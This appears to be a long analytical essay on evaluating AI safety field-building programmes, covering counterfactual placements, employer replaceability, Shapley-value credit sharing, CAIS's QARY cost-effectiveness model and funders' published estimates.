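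AISI's grant schemes are easier to evaluate than the institute itself. In February 2026, AISI announced the first 60 projects of its £27 million Alignment Project. A notice on Contracts Finder (2025), the government's procurement website, advertised grants of £50,000 to £200,000 from AISI's Challenge Fund. According to Beaumont, AISI's funding programmes attracted thousands of proposals in 2025, so there should be plenty of rejected applicants to compare with the winners. If AISI kept reviewers' scores, an evaluator could check in a few years how many narrowly rejected researchers did the work anyway.

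## Evidence from employers: whether a placement adds to the field

A placement adds to the field only if the fellow would not have entered it without the fellowship and the employer would not have filled the role with someone equally good. A fellowship can still report a placement when its fellow has only taken a job from an equally good applicant.

Lotteries and near-miss comparisons test whether a participant would have got the job without the programme. Only employers know whether they had another suitable candidate, and none of the 17 programmes in the 2026 audit had published anything about this.

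### How 15 new entrants can become three

The hypothetical fellowship with an 80% placement rate added 15 people to the field, because 65 of its 80 successful fellows would have entered it anyway. Suppose employers would have filled four in five of those 15 people's jobs with someone equally good. Then

net addition = 15 × (1 − 0.8) = 3

The fellowship can report 80 placements, but it has added three people to the field. That figure would be 1.5 if employers could have filled nine in ten of the jobs equally well, and 7.5 if they could have filled only half.

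The runner-up for a job is often slightly worse than the fellow who gets it. If the fellow does work worth 10 units a year and the runner-up would have done work worth 8, hiring the fellow adds 2. The gain also depends on what the runner-up does next. If they take another safety job that would have stayed empty, the field gains one full worker. If they take a job that someone else would have got, the same question applies to that person, and so on until someone fills a job that would have stayed empty or goes to work in another field.

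The number of posts can also grow with the supply of good candidates, because an employer with money to spare may create a post for someone excellent.

### What employers could record

How long a post stays open is an ambiguous measure of how hard it is to fill. *New talent is coming to AI safety what happens next* (2026) draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven people on the hiring side. One organisation received 670 applications for a single post, and one hiring manager routinely found at least 20 candidates a round who seemed ready to advance. Yet posts stayed open for months, and some employers preferred to leave a post empty rather than risk a bad hire. One senior professional went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team.

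A post could therefore stay open for eight months because nobody suitable applied, or because the employer spent that time interviewing suitable people. Recording the date when the employer first had a candidate it was willing to hire would distinguish the two cases.

A re-advertised post is somewhat better evidence, because an employer that advertises again has usually found nobody it wanted the first time. The evaluator would still need to check that the second advert is for the same job, not an additional one.

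The number of applicants per hire can greatly overstate how many people are available for each post. If 200 people each apply for 30 of the same 60 posts, each post will have 100 applicants on average, although there are only 3.3 people per post. AI-written applications inflate the number further, and one recruiter had met applicants who could not discuss the experience on their own CVs. Evaluators would learn more by counting the people who passed a work test, each only once across all employers.

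Some of this information is already public. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) covers 69 roles that were open on 17 June, taken directly from the hiring systems of eight AI safety organisations. Only 6% were open to people early in their careers, while 46% had explicitly senior titles. However, a snapshot over-represents posts that take a long time to fill. If employers advertise 12 junior and 12 senior posts a year, and fill the junior ones in one month and the senior ones in six, then on a typical day one junior post and six senior ones will be open. Collecting the same data every week would correct this and measure how long vacancies last.

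The most direct approach is to ask the hiring manager, on the day a candidate accepts, to write down who was next in line, how that person scored, and whether the organisation would otherwise have hired the runner-up, advertised again or left the post empty. This takes two minutes, and the answers would be less reliable six months later, when the manager will know the new colleague well and may barely remember the runner-up.

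When the preferred candidate turns a job down, the employer finds out what happens without them. An evaluator could collect 50 refused offers from several organisations. If 40 of the posts soon went to people with similar work-test scores, that would be good evidence that about four in five preferred candidates could be replaced by someone similar. However, people who refuse offers often have better ones, so they may be harder to replace than most.

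An older way to measure a hire's value is to ask employers how much in donations they would give up to keep that person. 80,000 Hours asked leaders of effective altruism organisations this about a recent recruit in 2017 and 2018. *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value on their previous hire* (80,000 Hours, 2018) reports median answers of several hundred thousand dollars for a junior employee and millions for a senior one. Commenters wondered why organisations that valued staff so highly hired so few. 80,000 Hours replied that new organisations are usually advised to hire slowly, because rapid hiring makes a team hard to coordinate.

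The question also measures the value of keeping an employee, not how replaceable they were when hired. Losing an employee means losing everything they have learned and running another hiring round. A manager might pay $300,000 to avoid that, but only $20,000 to hire the same person instead of the runner-up.

### The headhunting cases

80,000 Hours also sends employers lists of possible candidates for their vacancies. In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours (2025) counts 15 cases that year in which a search led to someone taking a role that would probably have stayed unfilled. It acknowledges that counterfactuals are hard to establish in headhunting. Its evidence is that the employers were not otherwise considering these candidates, who had not applied by any other route.

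This is closer to employer-side evidence than anything in the audited programmes' reports. It shows that those employers would probably not have hired those particular people otherwise. It does not show that the posts would have stayed empty, because an employer can be unaware of one good candidate and still have others on its shortlist.

Between the start of 2025 and August 2026, the service helped to place more than 40 people, according to De Santis in *80,000 Hours is hiring for 6 roles*. About half of the people eventually hired for the roles it tried to fill had never been in its database of more than 16,000 candidates. Employers evidently find people in other ways, though this doesn't tell us how good those people were.

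Between 2023 and mid-2025, 80,000 Hours ran 491 searches and learned of 24 placements in which the search had made some difference. It could learn more from its unsuccessful searches by asking those employers what became of their vacancies. If most had soon hired someone they were happy with, employers would probably have filled many of the 15 posts without its help too. The comparison would be imperfect, because an employer with a strong shortlist has less reason to contact a stranger on a headhunter's list.

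80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* on late 2025 reports a survey of where employers' top candidates came from. Among the 45 employers who gave usable answers, the 80,000 Hours job board accounted for 20.8% of top candidates, so there were almost four from elsewhere for every one from the board. This average could hide some posts with only one good candidate, where the board would matter most. Fellowships could ask employers the same question about their alumni, post by post.

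### Whether the field is short of people

In April 2026, a field-builder who had recently entered AI safety reviewed about three years of published material on the field's hiring needs. She reported that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows would graduate from research programmes that year. Some people do more than one fellowship, so the number of individuals will be smaller. She concluded that the field had a strong supply of junior researchers but was short of senior researchers to mentor them, and of experienced operations staff, field-builders and grantmakers.

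She also warned that much of her evidence came from a few organisations, especially MATS and Coefficient Giving, and that there was almost no public information about hiring in AI policy.

Kairos and Constellation, which run talent programmes, give the same range for the number of fellows. In their experience, an advert for a research job often attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while one for a non-research job may attract hundreds, of whom only zero to five meet the core requirements. They also think additional researchers now contribute less than they used to, especially outside the top 10%. They published these claims while launching a programme for generalists, so they had an interest in finding a shortage of generalists.

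Interviews by MATS, which mainly trains researchers, are harder to dismiss on those grounds. In late 2025 it spoke to 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They described a shortage of people able to supervise junior staff, which made employers extremely selective even when they had money to hire. If a field has 50 supervisors who can each manage four junior researchers, it has room for 200, however many are looking for work. Another fellow then increases the number of researchers the field can employ only by needing little supervision or by eventually becoming a supervisor.

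Employers can still find hiring hard. In May 2026, Coefficient Giving extended the deadline for its grantmaking jobs because too few people had applied. It routinely closes hiring rounds with fewer hires than planned. It says that when a strong candidate refuses an offer, the result is often one fewer grantmaker rather than a slightly worse one. Evaluators need this kind of information, but Coefficient Giving gave it in a recruitment appeal and without numbers.

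Scott Alexander, a blogger who has also worked as a temporary grantmaker, questioned the appeal. A colleague at Coefficient Giving had told him that the organisation needed people with about six years' experience. He argued that, if so, the advert should say that, or thousands of clever people would apply only to learn that none of them were suitable. The appeal's author replied that generalist roles often suited recent graduates and named four on his own team, but said that the organisation could take on only a limited number without more experienced managers. Another commenter pointed out that all four had been to Harvard or Oxford.

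An employer can have hundreds of applicants and still have nobody it is willing to hire, so a surplus of junior researchers and a shortage of grantmakers can both be real. Replaceability therefore has to be estimated separately for each type of job. Suppose 12 of the 15 additional entrants become junior researchers, whom employers could have replaced 90% of the time, and three become operations managers, whom they could have replaced 40% of the time. The net addition is

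12 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.6 = 1.2 + 1.8 = 3

The three managers account for more than half of the growth, but a placement rate gives them a fifth of the combined weight of the 15 entrants.

### Screening, speed and new organisations

A programme can be useful even if employers could have filled every job without it, because it may help them choose better people. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and, according to its staff, 4.3% of first-stage applicants in summer 2025. Participants then spend months working with a researcher whom employers may know. The hiring managers MATS interviewed trusted direct experience of working with someone, or a strong recommendation from a colleague they respected, more than interviews or publications.

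Suppose two candidates look identical on paper, but one will do work worth 10 units a year and the other work worth 2. An employer that picks at random gets 6 on average. If a fellowship reveals which candidate is better, the employer gets 10. The fellowship has added 4 units a year on average without teaching anyone anything or increasing the number of people in the field.

Ten weeks of training may be an expensive way to screen people. Some of the employers wanted four-week work trials, which they thought could screen four or five times as many. Others found that even three months was often too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who do well under close supervision. Screening also helps only if it is accurate. If employers start to treat a fellowship as a requirement, they will overlook good people it rejected by mistake.

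Faster hiring has value of its own. In the example, employers would eventually have filled 12 of the 15 jobs with someone equally good. If the fellowship let them fill each of those 12 jobs four months sooner, it added four years of work (12 × 4 months), in addition to the work of the three extra people.

Programmes can also reach people who would never have seen a job advert. This matters most for senior roles, where employers have the fewest alternatives. But the 18 professionals interviewed in 2026, who had 15 years' experience on average, had already heard that the field needed people like them, and some had left well-paid jobs. Several hiring organisations had trouble interpreting experience from outside the field, so recruiting more such people may not fill more jobs. A programme could help more by giving them a project that AI safety employers know how to judge.

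Founders are the strongest exception to replaceability, because they create jobs instead of competing for them. Pivotal, a research fellowship with 129 alumni, reports that a handful have founded organisations, including PRISM Evals and Catalyze Impact. MATS added a track for founders and field-builders in autumn 2026. But a new organisation has to find money and staff, and if it hires an operations manager away from another safety group, an evaluator should subtract what that group loses.

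### Sharing credit between programmes

Even a person who certainly adds to the field may have passed through several programmes. Sempere (2019) points out in *Shapley values* that the programmes' claims can add up to more than the actual effect if each counts its full counterfactual impact.

Suppose a student attends a university reading group and then a fellowship before entering the field. Without the group she would not have applied to the fellowship, and without the fellowship she would have gone into banking. Each programme can correctly claim one additional researcher, so their claims add up to two, although only one person entered the field.

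Sempere recommends the Shapley value, a way of dividing credit that comes from cooperative game theory. Imagine adding the programmes one at a time, in every possible order, and noting how much each adds when it arrives. A programme's Shapley value is the average of those amounts. If v is the number of additional researchers with a given set of programmes, then for two programmes A and B

Shapley value of A = ½[v(A) − v(neither)] + ½[v(A and B) − v(B)]

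In the student's case, A adds nothing if it comes first and one researcher if it comes second, so it gets ½(0) + ½(1) = ½. B gets the other half.

The same method works when neither programme is necessary. Suppose that out of 100 students, 10 would enter the field with no programme, 20 with only the reading group, 50 with only the fellowship and 80 with both, so together the programmes add 70 people.

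| Case | Total effect | Simple counterfactual credit | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both programmes necessary | 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | ½ + ½ = 1 |
| Either programme sufficient | 1 | 0 + 0 = 0 | ½ + ½ = 1 |
| The 100 students | 70 | 30 + 60 = 90 | 20 + 50 = 70 |

Shapley values always add up to the total effect. Sempere also lists other attractive properties, such as giving no credit to a participant that never makes a difference. But critics argue that a funder choosing whether to support one programme needs the simple counterfactual. If the reading group will run regardless, closing the fellowship loses the whole researcher, even though the Shapley value credits the fellowship with only half.

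That argument works for one decision at a time but can fail when several funders reason the same way. Suppose the student's career is worth $150,000 to each of two funders, and each programme costs $100,000 to run for her. Each funder expects the other to pay for one programme, so it counts the full $150,000 as the return on its own $100,000 and agrees to fund the other. Together they spend $200,000 to get $150,000. If they used Shapley values, each would count only $75,000 and decline. A single funder that pays for both programmes, as Coefficient Giving sometimes does, can avoid the problem by comparing the total cost with the total effect.

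Shapley values also depend on which contributors are counted. If the student's mentor and her employer were necessary too, each programme's share falls from a half to a quarter. The calculation also needs an estimate of what would have happened with every combination of programmes, which means four estimates for two programmes and 32 for five. Given those estimates, the method divides an effect fairly, but it can't produce them.

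### Harms that placement counts miss

Some people go from a safety programme into jobs making AI systems more powerful. Suppose the fellowship that added three people to safety work also led two people to take such jobs, and that each of those two does enough harm to cancel out the good done by two safety researchers. The net effect is 3 − (2 × 2) = −1, equivalent to losing one safety researcher.

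Replaceability applies to harm as well. If AI companies would have filled four in five of those jobs equally well, the expected harm falls from 4 to 0.8 and the fellowship has a net benefit of 2.2. Discounting safety placements because employers had other candidates, without checking whether AI companies did too, would be inconsistent. The discount should be smaller for someone with a rare skill, and it may not apply to someone who founds a new AI company.

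A surplus of fellows makes this harm more likely. If programmes train 2,000 people and safety organisations have room for 500, the other 1,500 will still have learned how to build and test AI models, and companies outside the safety field will want to hire some of them. A programme that publishes only its successful placements leaves these people out of its results.

Unsuccessful applications also take time. If each of the 670 applicants for one post spent three hours on the form, together they spent about 2,000 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work.

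Headhunting can shift a shortage from one organisation to another. After a complaint concerning IDinsight, a research organisation, Luisa, who worked on searches for 80,000 Hours, acknowledged that they sometimes involved approaching people who already had jobs. The new employer gains an experienced person, but the old one loses whatever it spent on training them and has to hire again. If both organisations do safety work, the headhunter can report a placement even though the field has gained nobody.

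Fellowships also take up the time of senior researchers, whom the field lacks most. A cohort of 120 fellows who each get three hours of mentoring a week for ten weeks uses 3,600 hours, or about two years of one person's work. That may be an excellent use of the mentors' time if some fellows become mentors themselves. But if most only displace equally good candidates for junior jobs, the mentors might have added more by supervising new staff at their own organisations.

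## Cost-effectiveness models and funders' own estimates

Suppose the hypothetical fellowship with 100 fellows costs $5 million. That is $62,500 for each of the 80 placements, about $333,000 for each of the 15 people who would not otherwise have entered the field, and about $1.7 million for each of the three additional people left after allowing for the other candidates employers could have hired. To decide whether three extra people justify $5 million, a funder has to compare them with what the money could have bought elsewhere, such as a conference or a research grant. A cost-effectiveness model is meant to express the value of all these options in one unit.

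### The quality-adjusted research year

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit that does research and field-building, has made the most detailed public attempt to model the cost-effectiveness of AI safety field-building. Its *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) models events for people who already work in machine learning. CAIS also built companion models of programmes for students.

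Its unit is the quality-adjusted research year, or QARY. One QARY is 2,000 hours of research, done now, by a research scientist of average ability for the machine learning community, who is at peak productivity and works on adversarial robustness (making AI systems resist inputs designed to fool them). Other work counts for more or less than this. For one participant,

QARYs = s × a × ∫₀⁶⁰ h(t) · r(t) · p(t) · d(t) · q(t) dt

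Here t is the number of years since the programme began, and

- s is the value of an hour of this person's work relative to a scientist's. CAIS uses 10 for a professor, 1 for a scientist, and 0.1 for an engineer or a PhD student.
- a is ability, where 1 is average.
- h is the share of a full working year spent on research.
- r is the relevance of the research. Adversarial robustness scores 1, and research on trojans (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave) scores 10.
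- p is productivity relative to the person's peak.
- d is a time discount, which makes research 20% less valuable for each year of delay.
- q is the probability that the person still works in AI.

CAIS calculates this with and without the programme, adds up the differences for all participants, and divides by the cost in millions of dollars.

The term s reflects a student's chance of becoming a researcher. CAIS values a PhD student at about 0.67 after graduation, averaging over the jobs they might get. A 5% chance of becoming a professor, 15% of becoming a scientist and 20% of becoming an engineer would give this result (0.05 × 10 + 0.15 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.1). Three-quarters of the student's value would then come from the chance of a professorship. Halving the weight on professors would cut the total to 0.42.

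In CAIS's simplest example, a $100,000 programme reaches 100 average scientists. Each has a 1% chance of spending the next 60 years on adversarial robustness instead of something irrelevant to safety. With no discounting, the programme produces an expected 60 × 0.01 = 0.6 QARYs per scientist, which is 60 QARYs in total, or 600 per $1 million.

### Rebuilding one estimate

CAIS's best-scoring programme was a social at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. It cost $5,200, and CAIS estimated that it produced 150 QARYs. The published figures are detailed enough to reconstruct the estimate.

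About 300 people attended. Many were professors, who count ten times, so together they were worth about 667 scientists. A reader who examined the code found that CAIS expected the average relevance of their research to rise from 0.206 to 0.2574, an increase of 0.0514. The gain is therefore

667 × 0.0514 ≈ 34 QARYs a year

Over 60 years, this comes to about 2,060, close to the 2,100 that CAIS reports before discounting. At a discount of 20% a year, 60 years of research is worth about 4.5 years today, which reduces the total to 154. CAIS's figure, after smaller adjustments for productivity and for people leaving AI, is 150. Dividing 150 QARYs by $5,200 gives about 29,000 QARYs per $1 million.

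The Center for AI Safety compared three of its own events with two hypothetical grants. One would pay a scientist to work on trojans for a year, and the other would pay a PhD student to do so for five years.

| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS social | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| NeurIPS workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge (a prize) | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
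| Fund a scientist | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Fund a PhD student | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

The social comes out 170 times as cost-effective as funding a scientist, mainly because it cost about $15 a head. But spending $1 million on socials would not produce 29,000 quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). That would take nearly 200 socials, and there are not enough conferences to host them. A second social at the same conference would mostly attract the same people. CAIS also notes that socials are harder to expand than workshops and prizes, and it did not conclude that the other two events were a waste of money.

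### How far the ranking moves

A sensitivity analysis varies one uncertain input at a time to see how much the result changes. The social's effect on attendees' research is the obvious input to test here, because nobody measured it.

If one professor switched from irrelevant research to trojans for the rest of a career, the gain would be 10 × 10 × 4.5, or about 450 QARYs. CAIS's 150 QARYs, from a 0.0514 increase in relevance, are therefore equivalent to a one-in-three chance that the social caused one professor out of 300 attendees to switch. The next table changes that chance and leaves the other programmes unchanged.

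| Chance that one professor switches because of the social | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million | Rank among the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3 (equivalent to CAIS's estimate) | 150 | 29,000 | 1st |
| 3% | 13 | 2,600 | 2nd |
| 0.3% | 1.3 | 260 | 3rd |
| 0.03% | 0.13 | 26 | 5th |

An organiser could not tell a 3% chance from a 0.3% chance by watching people chat over drinks. CAIS accepts that inputs of this kind can greatly affect an estimate, and calculates that two plausible views about relevance could produce results more than a thousand times apart.

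A much smaller error would change the prize's rank. If CAIS overestimated the prize's effect by a factor of 2.5, the prize would fall from 390 to 156 QARYs per $1 million, below funding a scientist. CAIS assumed that half of the contestants' research was already on trojans and that the prize shifted a further 2% of their research to the topic, raising average relevance from 5.05 to 5.15. But that increase corresponds to shifting 2% of the other half, or 1% of all their research. Shifting 2% of all their research would raise average relevance to about 5.25 and nearly double the lasting benefit. The prize would then score up to about 780 QARYs per $1 million, still well below the workshop.

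The time discount affects these three events about equally, so it hardly changes their order. It matters more when a funder compares events for professionals with programmes for students. According to the Center for AI Safety, a 20% annual discount makes one year of research today worth six years of research eight years from now. That is roughly when a student now entering their third year of university would finish a PhD. For someone who thinks that research becomes 20% *more* valuable each year, because future AI systems will be better to study, a year of research today is worth only 0.23 of a year then.

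CAIS defends its 20% by arguing that new research fields often grow exponentially, so people who join early have an outsized influence, but it also considers 30% plausible. The choice can reverse a ranking. Before adjusting for time, productivity and people leaving AI, CAIS estimated 18,000 QARYs per $1 million for undergraduate research stipends and 5,500 for the prize. After the adjustments, the estimates were 340 for the stipends and 390 for the prize.

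Errors in several inputs also compound. Suppose a model multiplies four independent inputs, each with a plausible range from a third of the best guess to three times it. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the range for the product runs from a ninth of the best guess to nine times it. A programme with an estimate of 390 might be worth from 43 to 3,500. When a funder compares two programmes, the inputs they share cancel out, but the effect on participants does not, because it is different for each programme.

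### Objections to the model

One reader calculated that the social produced about half a QARY per attendee and found this surprisingly high. The reader also noticed that one part of the calculation assumed 400 attendees while another used an average of about 312. Correcting the first figure to match the second would raise the estimated benefit by 28%. The reader mainly doubted the effect itself.

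Another reader asked how CAIS estimated how many people changed direction. The modellers replied that they had asked people with direct experience of the events what participants worked on before and after, and combined the answers with CAIS's own views about relevance. They argued that the ranking did not depend much on these guesses, because the events' effects on participants differed only about twofold, while the cost per participant differed about twentyfold. But the twofold figure comes from the same guesses, so this argument offers little reassurance. The reader answered that the model seemed useful for turning intuitions into decisions, but much less useful to people who did not share the intuitions.

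CAIS said that most of its assumptions came from "a short moment of thought" and were later adjusted for consistency. As a better method, it recommended comparing participants' research records before and after an event with those of a control group.

The baselines confused several readers, who wondered how one year of funding could buy 84 years of research. CAIS assumed that the scientist was ten times as able as the average researcher and worked on a topic ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. Multiplying these gives 100 QARYs, which discounting and productivity reduce to 84. The PhD student scores much lower despite getting five years of funding, because CAIS gives a student's work a tenth of the weight of a scientist's and assumes that students are about half as productive as they will be at their peak.

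A more serious problem is that CAIS assumes an event changes people's research for decades, but that the scientist stops working on trojans when the grant ends. If a third of the scientist's later research stayed on the topic, the grant would produce about 200 QARYs, or 400 per $1 million, which is more than the prize. People who spend a year on a subject full-time seem at least as likely to continue with it as people who enter a competition.

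QARYs also give no value to the work of politicians, lobbyists or military leaders, as the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) acknowledges. A policy fellowship whose alumni all went into government would score zero unless they did research there. CAIS suggests setting an exchange rate between QARYs and other outcomes, but that rate would be another guess.

A simpler model divides a programme's cost by the number of new researchers. The outside assessors of AI Safety Camp reported a preliminary figure of about $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher. If every one of them became an average scientist working on adversarial robustness, the camp would produce at most about 150 to 370 QARYs per $1 million after applying CAIS's discount. But this assumes that none of them would have entered the field without the camp, and this counterfactual is still the most important input. If four in five would have entered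 anyway, the cost rises to $60,000 to $150,000 per additional researcher, and the output falls to at most about 30 to 75 QARYs per $1 million.

### Manifund's estimates for videos

In September 2025, Chen and Abramovitch published *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, a first attempt at what they call a "GiveWell for AI safety". GiveWell recommends global health charities and publishes the spreadsheets behind its recommendations. Chen works at Manifund, which funds AI safety videos among other projects, and Abramovitch helps decide where some of its money goes. They began with videos because view counts are public.

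Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer-minute:

views × length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

Qa measures the importance of the audience, where a random person is 1 and most audiences fall between 0.1 and 100. Qf measures how well the video conveys its message relative to an average video by Robert Miles, an early AI safety YouTuber. Qm measures how much the evaluator agrees with the message, on a scale from −1 to 1.

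Good channels produced roughly 150 to 300 of these minutes per dollar. For comparison, Chen and Abramovitch calculate that a dollar would buy about 8 ordinary minutes through YouTube advertising, or 10 by paying people the average global wage to watch.

The result of this comparison depends mostly on the weights. Abramovitch estimated that Miles had spent about $1 million over ten years and accumulated 31.6 million viewer-minutes, or about 32 per dollar, which is four times the figure for advertising. Abramovitch then gave Miles's audience a weight of 12, which raises his figure to about 380 per dollar, nearly 50 times that for advertising. He chose a high weight because almost everyone he asked thought of Miles first, and three people said they worked in AI safety because of the videos.

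Those three careers are arguably better evidence than the minutes. *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos*, a response published a few days later, praises the three quality factors but argues that viewer-minutes are the wrong proxy if the aim is to get people to act. A channel could ask its viewers what they had done as a result of watching, which would at least give funders an outcome to compare with a fellowship's. The answers would have the same weaknesses as those in an alumni survey.

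Chen and Abramovitch published their numbers, so the people they scored could check them. In the comments on *How cost effective are AI safety YouTubers*, a creator named Michael recalculated his score for short videos as 389 minutes per dollar instead of 18. He said the original figure undercounted viewing time for his videos by a factor of about ten, and his costs were $8,000, not $24,000.

Abramovitch stood by the higher cost and thought it should be $26,000, because Michael had worked unpaid before his grant began. He argued that creators could otherwise improve their scores by not paying themselves for a while. He is right, because a funder that pays for the next year of videos will have to pay for the creator's time. But Michael's viewing figures and a cost of $26,000 still give about 120 minutes per dollar, nearly seven times the published score.

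They also disagreed about quality. Abramovitch had given the short videos a combined weight of about 0.1, and Michael later proposed 1.0, which would multiply the score by ten again. Data on views or costs could not show which weight is right.

Chen and Abramovitch planned to extend their method to policy, research and field-building, including MATS. Field-building will be harder to assess this way, because a fellowship has no public count like a video's views, and one fellow who founds an organisation could matter more than all the others.

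### Coefficient Giving's estimated return

Coefficient Giving calculates returns for some of its field-building grants. In 2026, its Effective Giving & Careers team invited proposals from organisations that help people move into high-impact careers. The team received 474 applications, after putting only a 25% chance on getting more than 40. It had planned to spend about $5 million, but Coefficient Giving awarded $13,075,301 to 28 organisations. The grants' modelled average return was roughly $5,500 of social benefit per dollar.

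This is not an estimate for AI safety, because 13 of the 28 grants support careers in any of the funder's priority areas, and the most common focus among the other 15 is global health and development. It is also a forecast, since the organisations had only just been awarded the money. The estimates cover about 85% of the grants, and Coefficient Giving calls them early and uncertain.

The team weighted the average by the size of each grant, which is the correct way to calculate the return on the whole sum. But an average can hide large differences. If a tenth of the money had an expected return of 46,000 times and the rest 1,000 times, the average would be 5,500 times. A funder deciding whether to renew a grant would need to know which group that grant was in.

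For careers advice and fellowships, the most common kinds of grant, the team estimated how many high-impact career changes each organisation could bring about for its budget. The result depends on how many of the people who changed careers would have done so anyway. If an evaluator attributes half of the changes to the programme but the true share is a tenth, an estimated return of 5,500 falls to 1,100.

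Coefficient Giving also notes that applicants varied widely in how they monitored outcomes, and it is considering a project to set clearer standards. This variation deserves as much attention as the 5,500 figure, because a model can produce equally precise-looking returns for an organisation that has followed up all its alumni and one that has followed up none. Publishing the estimated share of career changes due to each programme, with the evidence for it, would let readers see which returns are based on follow-up.

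The funder's AI grantmakers have published less. Asya Bergal writes in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that in 2021 she split her time between technical safety grants and capacity-building. She came to think that the capacity-building team was several times more impactful, perhaps ten times, and moved to it full-time. She thinks the opportunities in technical grantmaking have since improved a lot. Bergal had direct experience of both kinds of grant, so her judgement carries some weight, but she gives no calculation that others could check. CAIS's model can't be used to confirm her judgement either, because its estimates for field-building range from 170 times as cost-effective as funding a scientist (the social) to about a thirty-sixth as cost-effective (the Atlas Fellowship, a $9 million programme for high school students).

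### Who should do the evaluating

Ryan Kidd, who directs MATS, objected to the 2026 audit's assumption that outside evaluations are better than what funders already do. He said that Coefficient Giving had conducted several highly detailed investigations of MATS's impact, none of them public, and he expected it had done the same for its other large grantees. In his view, Coefficient Giving employs most of the best people for this work, and evaluating an AI safety programme requires a detailed understanding of new research areas. People in the field still disagree, for example, about whether reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's ratings of their answers, has been good or bad for safety, so an evaluator who measured success by counting papers on it might be giving credit for harmful work.

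One critic replied that AI safety grantees often treat their field as an exception to the usual rules. Critics also pointed out that choosing grants and measuring effects are different skills, and that few AI safety specialists have any training in measuring effects. GiveWell decides which health programmes to recommend, but relies on specialists to measure what those programmes do. Others cared more about whether evaluations were published than whether they were independent. A published study can help applicants choose a programme, help organisers learn from each other, and let readers find mistakes. One commenter asked Coefficient Giving to start by releasing its rough calculations for grants of more than $10 million.

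Kidd then clarified that he would prefer a study by a capable independent team to an internal one. He doubted that such a team could hire enough people with the right knowledge, because even AI safety funders struggle to recruit. He would pay for a "GiveWell for AI safety" himself if MATS did not have an obvious conflict of interest.

The disagreement is therefore smaller than it first appeared. Kidd is right that someone has to judge whether a fellow's research is valuable, and that an outsider might do it badly. But counting how many fellows and how many narrowly rejected applicants entered the field takes no special knowledge of AI, so an outside evaluator could estimate how many people the programme added. Researchers could then rate each person's work without knowing which programme that person attended, and the funder could apply its own weights. If the weights are public, readers who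 disagree with them can substitute others and keep the rest of the analysis.

Outsiders can't judge the quality of Coefficient Giving's unpublished studies or see what share of MATS's placements the funder credited to the programme. Coefficient Giving also chose the grants it is evaluating, so its staff have a reason to prefer a high share. Manifund's estimates were probably much rougher than these studies, but readers found errors in them because the numbers were public.

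A funder can also evaluate its own grants in public. GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026) reviews its funding of New Incentives, which makes cash transfers in Nigeria to encourage childhood vaccination. The programme was about twice as cost-effective as GiveWell had originally forecast. GiveWell attributes this partly to economies of scale and efforts to cut costs, and partly to a fall in the value of the Nigerian currency, which meant each dollar bought more. The currency's fall was luck, and separating its effect from the others shows how much of the improvement GiveWell could expect elsewhere.

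Coefficient Giving could do the same with its 28 careers grants. It could publish how many career changes it expects from each organisation, how many it expects would have happened anyway, and the date it will check. Some of its assessments of staff and applicants will have to stay private, but these numbers need not identify anyone.

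## Goals and outcome measures that change during an evaluation

In AI safety, a funder's forecast of career changes often won't mean the same thing by the date set for checking it. Over the 18 months that the 2026 audit proposed waiting, a programme may change how it works, and people in the field may change their minds about which jobs count as safety work. AI systems may learn to do what the programme taught, and rejected applicants may have new alternatives. Any of these changes can raise or lower a programme's results, and each calls for a different response.

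### What can change before the results arrive

Changes to the programme are the easiest to track. MATS began reviewing applications centrally in summer 2026, so earlier rounds have no equivalent to the composite scores from that round. MATS notes that a proper comparison would require applying the new rubric to CVs from previous cohorts. That should be cheap, because a language model does the scoring, and it would give evaluators a consistent measure of applicants across several years.

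The definition of AI safety work also changes. Business Today's *Anthropic AI Safety Fellowship 2026*, from May, lists five tracks: AI safety, AI security, machine learning systems and performance, reinforcement learning, and economics and policy. Someone who spends four months debugging the training of large language models is on an "AI safety fellowship" according to the headline, but not on its safety track. In its 2024 survey, MATS counted alumni doing alignment work (78%), but on its website it now counts those in "alignment, transparency and security" (75%). The two figures can't be compared to tell whether placement has gone up or down.

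Each new programme changes what would have happened without similar existing ones. Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026) describes a paid programme running from September 2026 to February 2027, with mentors from OpenAI and desks in Berkeley. Applicants whom MATS rejected in 2025 did not have that option. In the example of the fellowship with 80 placements, 65 of the fellows would have entered the field anyway. If new competitors raise that number to 72, the fellowship's effect falls from 15 people to 8 even though its teaching has not got worse, so rewriting the curriculum would not address the cause.

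### The value of skills that AI systems are learning

The value of what a programme teaches can fall even if its alumni keep getting jobs. The clearest evidence so far comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), in which teams of five AI agents worked on ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, such as deception and telling users what they want to hear. The agents read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one chip, and used the score to choose their next attempt.

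For comparison, 28 researchers spent up to eight hours each developing a method. They had an average of 2.5 years' experience in technical AI safety, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten problems. Their ideas covered seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human method on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Each agent cost about $4 an hour, so this came to roughly $130 per problem, excluding the cost of training. The researchers earned $150 an hour, or up to $1,200 each for the full eight hours.

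The contest favoured the agents. The researchers could not test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some of those attempts will have scored well by luck. They also note that researchers at leading AI companies might have done better with more time and stronger incentives.

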